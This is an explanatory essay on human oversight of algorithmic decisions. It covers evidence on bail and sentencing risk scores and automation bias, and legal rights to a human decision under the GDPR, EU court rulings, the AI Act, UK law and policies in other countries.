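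The worse judges were also swayed by recent events. When a defendant awaiting trial was arrested for a serious violent crime and appeared before one of these judges, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no detectable reaction. In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also set fewer cash conditions and more often required supervision or treatment.

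Some of the apparent mistakes could be deliberate. A judge who is reluctant to jail young people may release them despite knowing the risk. But the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and most did worse than the algorithm even within groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge.

The study does not show what a judge can gain by asking questions, because these judges rarely asked the defendant anything. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge working this way would learn about the 23-year-old's time in custody only if somebody had put it in the report.

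### Sentencing advice in Virginia

In 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. When someone's score was low enough, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) that judges followed only 44 per cent of these recommendations.

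The box influenced sentences. Offenders who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But the total number of people locked up did not fall, apparently because judges treated an empty box as a reason to be harsher. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable improvement in public safety either.

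The judges' departures from the advice varied with the offender's age, sex and race. An appendix by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compares people with the same risk score and recommended sentence, and adjusts for differences between judges. Judges gave sentences about 23 per cent shorter to offenders under 23 than to older offenders, about 12 per cent shorter to women than to men, and about an eighth longer to Black offenders than to other offenders.

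Young people reoffend more often, but courts have traditionally considered them less blameworthy, so judges' leniency towards them was probably not a forecasting mistake. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only nine. If judges had always followed the score, offenders under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older offenders. Judges prevented most of that increase by departing from the score.

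The same discretion allowed judges to treat Black offenders more harshly than white offenders with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that introducing the score changed the racial gap across the state. But in the courts that responded most to the score, the racial gap in the chance of incarceration grew by about 4 percentage points. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which found that the advice helped low-risk offenders avoid incarceration but that racial bias persisted.

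The score influenced judges most in the first two years, when they gave an alternative punishment to between 45 and 50 per cent of the people recommended for one. By 2017 the share had fallen to between 35 and 40 per cent. One possible reason is that judges did not find the score useful, and they would have had some grounds, because its AUC was only about 0.58, not much better than tossing a coin.

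### Advice as protection from blame

Judges may follow advice because it protects them from blame, even if they learn nothing from it. Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only recommend longer sentences. Yet average sentences for rape then fell by about 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer giving a short sentence when they could point to a low score if the person reoffended.

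The economist Albright found a similar effect in bail cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent, possibly because judges expected less blame for a mistake. Pressure can also make judges stricter. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election. The misconduct rate barely changed, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

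Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of 22 studies of risk tools in *Impact of risk assessment instruments on rates of pretrial detention*. Courts and agencies that used the tools locked up fewer people, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 40 in 100 people would otherwise have been locked up, that ratio would reduce the number to about 30. Reoffending was slightly lower too. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the results were no longer significant once they excluded studies with a high risk of bias. Places that adopt a risk score often change other policies at the same time, so comparing results before and after can easily overstate the score's effect.

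### When people notice a machine's mistakes

Most of these judges were quick to reject advice, but this does not show whether people can recognise wrong advice. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score. For a time the program miscalculated some of its inputs, so the workers saw some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

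The workers probably noticed because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history themselves. Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications for childcare benefits were in a weaker position, because the system did not show them why a score was high.

In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed problems that the aid failed to point out and followed some of its wrong instructions even when other instruments contradicted them. In medicine, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated in a 2012 review that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

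Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think that the frequent overrides in court and the fading influence of Virginia's score should ease fears of automation bias. They also cite an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing a risk score. Their view is fair for judges who use risk scores, but it may not apply to other officials. Judges are used to relying on their own opinions about bail and sentencing, while a junior benefits officer may have little experience and a manager who counts completed cases. Staff took some part in many of Michigan's fraud findings, and a large share of those findings were still wrong.

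A reviewer can reject much of a machine's advice and still suffer from automation bias. A magistrate who overrides half of the recommendations to detain but never asks why a defendant missed court may still accept the ones that rest on a mistake in the record.

### Reviewing a finished draft

A risk score leaves the judge to find the reasons for a decision. A language model can provide the facts, the reasons and the result together, which may make its advice harder to resist. If the 23-year-old's file contains a letter about the time in custody and the model's draft leaves it out, the judge will notice the omission only if she reads the file.

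AI drafts can improve legal work. In a randomised trial that Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues reported in 2025, law students completed six legal tasks with or without AI. The tools generally improved the quality and speed of their work, although students who used one model, o1-preview, submitted some invented material. The trial used models that are now old, and it measured how well students wrote with help, not how well a judge detects a mistake in a persuasive draft.

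Two American cases from 2025 show that human review of AI-assisted work can be skipped. The federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for one draft and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other. The courts had issued both drafts without their usual checks.

Saving time can also conflict with careful review. Nevada hoped referees would spend only five minutes on an unemployment appeal. A referee working that fast could not read the hearing transcript and would have to trust the draft's account of it.

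### Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a human reviewer can make things worse. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The requirement then gives false reassurance. An agency can buy a poor system, promise that an official will catch its mistakes, and blame that official when one gets through.

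Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a program, that using one is appropriate and that its planned form of human review works. He then wants the public to be able to examine and approve this evidence. He does not propose removing the human reviewer.

The Allegheny workers and the best tenth of bail judges show that some people can review advice well. But they do not refute Green, because an agency cannot assume that its own staff will be equally good. A stronger objection is that nobody demands such proof from officials who work without a program, and their decisions may be worse. If the old process is causing great harm, waiting for evidence prolongs that harm. The agency could then run a randomised trial like Wisconsin's while it introduces the program, instead of just promising that somebody will check.

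### What makes review real

A reviewer needs enough time to find a mistake. A magistrate with 40 cases in a four-hour session has six minutes for each, which is not enough time to call another county's jail. If she quickly releases people with very low risk scores, she can spend longer on the doubtful cases.

She also needs information that the program did not use. If she sees only the recorded facts behind the score, she cannot discover that one of the absences was unavoidable. A court could have her question the defendant and write down a provisional decision before she sees the score. The score would then be less likely to shape what she looks for, and the court could later check whether seeing it had improved her decisions.

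Formal authority to override the advice is not enough if overriding it is risky or tiring. An official who must justify every override but can agree with one click will tend to agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that difference. Managers should also not set a target for the number of overrides, because the better and worse judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made about the same number.

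Finally, reviewers need to know how their decisions turned out. A court can at least tell each judge how often the people she released came back to court. It can also record the reason for each override and check whether that reason predicts who comes back. If people with out-of-state addresses come to court as often as others with the same score, judges should stop jailing people for having one. The results would reflect more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

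An agency can test its reviewers by mixing wrong recommendations into a set of practice cases. The share of wrong recommendations the reviewers reject is c in the formula above, and the share of correct ones they reject is s. If the agency also estimates how often the real program is wrong, it can calculate whether review is likely to remove more mistakes than it adds.

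## Legal rights to a human decision

Some agencies test whether their reviewers catch mistakes, but many trust reviewers to be careful. The people whose cases these agencies handle usually have no say in this, so lawmakers in many places have tried to give them a legal right to a human decision. "A right to a human decision" can refer to at least four different rights.

### Four different rights

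Suppose a welfare office's program concludes that a claimant has hidden some income and should lose a benefit.

| Right | What the office must do |
|---|---|
| To have a human decide | Keep paying until an official has considered the case and decided to stop |
| To have a human review the decision | Have an official check the decision after the program has stopped the payment |
| To contest the decision | Consider the claimant's evidence and arguments, and restore the benefit if they are right |
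| To receive an explanation | Tell the claimant how the program reached its result |

A claimant can have one of these rights without the others. An official could review the file and confirm the decision without hearing from the claimant. A claimant could contest the decision by sending payslips to a second program, which could restore the benefit without any official taking part. An explanation may show that the program used the wrong income figure without giving the claimant a way to correct it.

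Requiring a human decision before each payment delays payments that a program could make at once. A right to review afterwards avoids that delay, but if the program stops a payment, the review may come too late for a family that cannot pay this month's rent. A human decision beforehand therefore matters more when the state is taking something away.

*The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, finds that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of the right. They include the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. The paper distinguishes three main forms: contesting a machine's decision before a human reviewer, opting out of machine decisions, and excluding machines from certain decisions. Unlike opting out, exclusion also binds people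 who would prefer a machine because they expect officials to be prejudiced.

Many of these endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which people usually cannot enforce in court. In 2022, the White House proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate", but the proposal had no legal force. Treaties can make the right legally binding. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* reports that an African Union convention containing the right took effect in June 2023. A Council of Europe convention of 2018 would protect people from significant automated decisions made without considering their views, but it needs 38 ratifications to take effect.

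### Article 22 and its exceptions

The best-known right to a human decision is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit or refusing a loan would normally qualify, but choosing which advertisement to show someone usually would not.

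An organisation may still let a machine decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the organisation and the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The person then has a right to have a human review the decision, rather than make it in the first place. A separate article gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

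The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation can avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the program recommends. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many automated decisions fall outside the rule for this reason, and that an earlier European version had little practical effect. European regulators have responded by requiring meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

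Courts can test whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and treated their involvement as little more than symbolic.

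A separate EU directive, rather than Article 22 of the GDPR, covers police and criminal courts acting in criminal matters. It bans them from making harmful decisions by machine alone unless a law authorises this and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. The directive would apply if the 23-year-old were arrested in Europe.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. The company gave a general outline but kept the details secret, and said that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

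In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan to someone with a low score. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision, because applicants would then have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score. They also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a general ban on such automated decisions, which applies even if the person never objects.

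An applicant can now turn to the scoring company as well as the lender. The company must show that an exception covers its scoring, and must provide a human who can reconsider the score. That person can correct a mistaken record of an unpaid bill but cannot grant the loan.

The ruling's effect on a welfare decision depends on how the office uses the score. If officials stop the payments of nearly everyone with a high fraud score, the score probably counts as a decision even though an official signs each letter. The office would then need a law that authorises automated decisions, since it has no contract with claimants, and people who need money for rent cannot freely consent. The court indicated that such a law must allow people to obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a high score only leads an official to telephone the claimant, Article 22 probably does not apply. Amsterdam's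 Smart Check falls between these cases, because its flags led to investigations that could include a home visit. It is less certain that the ruling covers scores an office produces for its own staff, since SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies.

The court did not set a numerical threshold for "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement between officials and the score would not be enough to prove strong reliance. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges usually made the recommended choice even when they had not seen the advice. An agency could measure its officials' reliance by withholding the score in a random sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the ones made when officials saw it.

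### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated their credit too poor. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the scoring company had actually applied to their data.

The company cannot meet this duty by sending a complicated formula, or a description of every step of the calculation that is too long for the person to follow. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For instance, a refused customer might learn that they would have got the contract if the company's records had shown one unpaid bill instead of two. If one of those bills belonged to somebody with the same name, the customer would know what to correct.

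The court also limited companies' use of trade secrecy to refuse requests. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. Austria could not keep a rule that normally allowed such refusals.

Such an explanation could have exposed the central mistake in Robodebt. An honest welfare claimant would have learned that the debt would disappear if the program used the actual dates of work.

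*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the EU right as a right to an account of how a person's data led to the result, with enough detail to check and contest it. It cites Edwards and Veale's warning that even an accurate explanation is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to correct or challenge anything.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations alone do not satisfy the right to contest, which the GDPR barely defines. It suggests that people may also need evidence of predictive multiplicity, where several equally good models give different answers about the same person. Suppose a lender could have used any of ten equally accurate models, four of which would have approved an applicant it rejected. That disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the application, but an explanation of the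 model the lender used would not reveal it.

### The EU's AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly places duties on the developers and users of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and does not give people a general right to a human decision. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness or the risk that somebody will offend. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* also lists systems that draft judgments.

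Developers of these systems will have to use suitable data, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, including by helping overseers guard against automation bias. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Public bodies will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

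Few of these duties applied in December 2026. Most were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act shortly before then to postpone them, partly because technical standards were late.

| EU rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force |
| AI Act's ban on some predictions of individual crime | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in justice, policing, credit and benefits | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
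| The same duties for public authorities' older systems | Authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI Act's right to an explanation | Exists on paper, without practical effect yet |

The rules are more lenient for private companies' older systems. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027, the new duties will not apply to it unless the bank or the developer later changes the system's design significantly. Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* argued that postponement would weaken the law at a critical moment.

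The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based entirely on profiling people or assessing their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

Under the right to an explanation in Article 86, a person harmed by a decision can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. But the right applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems do not apply yet. The Commission told member states in December 2025 that Article 86 would have no practical effect during such a delay, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

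Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not, although an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may add little to the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, but it covers decisions that officials make on the basis of a system's output, while Article 22 covers only those made solely by machine. A claimant whose caseworker gave some weight to a fraud score could therefore use Article 86 even if the caseworker had reviewed the file properly.

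In another respect, the GDPR is broader than the AI Act, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies however simple the calculation is. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a program like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it.

### Britain's more permissive rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now let machines make most significant decisions alone, without showing that a contract, a specific law or consent permits it. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

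The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A lender that uses only payment records can refuse a loan automatically and offer a review afterwards, but a welfare office that uses medical records has much less freedom to decide disability claims this way.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The data protection regulator consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK ICO Opens AI Decision-Making Consultation* (2026). British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because the EU court made it after Britain left the EU.

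### Decisions reserved for people

Some governments exclude machines from particular decisions. In 1978, France banned judges from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Germany's administrative procedure law allows an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. An agency could therefore automate a fixed tax calculation but not a decision about whether a family's circumstances amount to "hardship".

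Under Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies, a system may decide alone when the likely impact is low or moderate, but a human must make the final decision when it is high or very high. This is a sensible way to limit delays, but it depends on agencies assessing the impact honestly, and an agency under pressure to save money has a reason to underestimate it.

In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted an AI policy for the state's lower courts in July 2025. Judges there may use approved AI tools for limited purposes, but not to reach findings, orders or judgments. The judiciary of England and Wales gives its judges more freedom and makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name. In the United States, interim guidance for the federal courts in 2025 warned against delegating core judicial functions to AI.

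These policies are hard to monitor. A judge in Kerala who asks a chatbot which side has the better case and then writes the judgment herself has broken the policy, but nobody reading the judgment could tell. In England, a judge who signs a draft without checking it accepts responsibility for reasoning that she may not be able to explain. Courts could require judges to keep their prompts and the resulting drafts, so that an appeal court could examine them when a party has grounds to complain.

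### The case against a right to a human

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers four possible justifications for such a right: the accuracy of decisions, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand for individual consideration, and wider harms to society. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right. Because people choose a program's data and goals, Huq thinks the dispute is about when humans should be involved rather than whether they are.

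Huq proposes that people should have a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Such a decision would need accurate probabilities and would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality. The argument covers decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which good historical data exist, such as welfare, bail and some sentencing decisions. It does not cover many of the questions that courts settle at trial.

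Huq gives one example that supports a right to a human decision and another that counts against it. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, could not get housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. But in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a program that was very good at locating defective water pipes. People then chose where to dig and found defective pipes far less often.

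In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese agrees with Huq and argues that people should have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Officials already make many important decisions, such as stopping someone in the street, without giving reasons, and some claimants wait years for an answer. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) similarly argues that policymakers should count the harm of keeping existing methods as well as the risks of AI.

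This position depends on machines deciding better than people in the task concerned, and on somebody being able to check that they do. The New York simulations support it for some bail decisions. But few studies of sentencing scores report whether the scores' probabilities are accurate, and in Wisconsin the PSA's recommendations did worse than judges' decisions.

A right to a well-calibrated decision would also be difficult for one person to enforce. Suppose a score gives a 35 per cent risk of missing court to people whose real risk is 22 per cent. A defendant who comes to court hasn't shown that the score was wrong, because 65 of every 100 people with that score would come even if it were right. Checking the records of 100 released people with that score would reveal the error about four times in five, by the usual statistical standard, but a defendant doesn't have those records. To enforce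 the right, a regulator would have to collect them or a court would have to order their disclosure.

### Human involvement elsewhere in the process

In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Adams-Prassl argues that the right in Article 22 has failed at everything it was supposed to do, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. The paper proposes involving people "before, after, and above the loop" instead of relying on one person to check each decision. For example, a city might consult residents before building a system, hear complaints afterwards and appoint an independent body to audit the whole programme.

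The right to a human decision does not seem to have failed completely. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings gave people access to information they could not get before, and the Amsterdam court did not accept Uber's account of its reviewers. The evidence on accuracy is also mixed, since some reviewers do catch a program's mistakes.

Adams-Prassl's alternative of involving people at other stages also needs evidence, because it can fail too, as consultation did with Smart Check and appeals did with Robodebt. These measures help only if somebody has to act on the results, for instance if a set number of successful appeals automatically suspends the program.

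### Powers that should stay with people

The strongest defence of a human decision holds even if people are no more accurate than machines. Farooqui (2026) argues in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* that the right protects fair trials. Endicott and Yeung's view that a community must act through officials who can give reasons leads to a similar conclusion, as does the idea that those who judge should be open to judgement. On these views, a person facing prison is entitled to a human judge even if a program would make slightly fewer mistakes.

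Even this defence holds only if the judge actually makes the decision and somebody can question, reverse or remove her if she makes it badly. If she signs whatever the program drafts, the defendant gets neither an accountable decision nor the benefit of a machine that is openly in charge. The defence also depends on how much more accurate the machine is. Many people would accept one extra mistake in 10,000 verdicts to keep human judges, but far fewer would accept one in ten.

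Anyone defending a right to a human decision must also identify which powers it covers. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Right to a human decision* points out that lawyers have no consistent account of which interest the existing rules protect. Without one, they cannot reliably tell when human judgement is missing or what a person who intervenes must do. A well-trained clerk with the right records may be enough if the purpose is to correct errors. But if the purpose is to make someone answer for the use of force against a citizen, a judge or an official whom the public can hold to account should make the decision.
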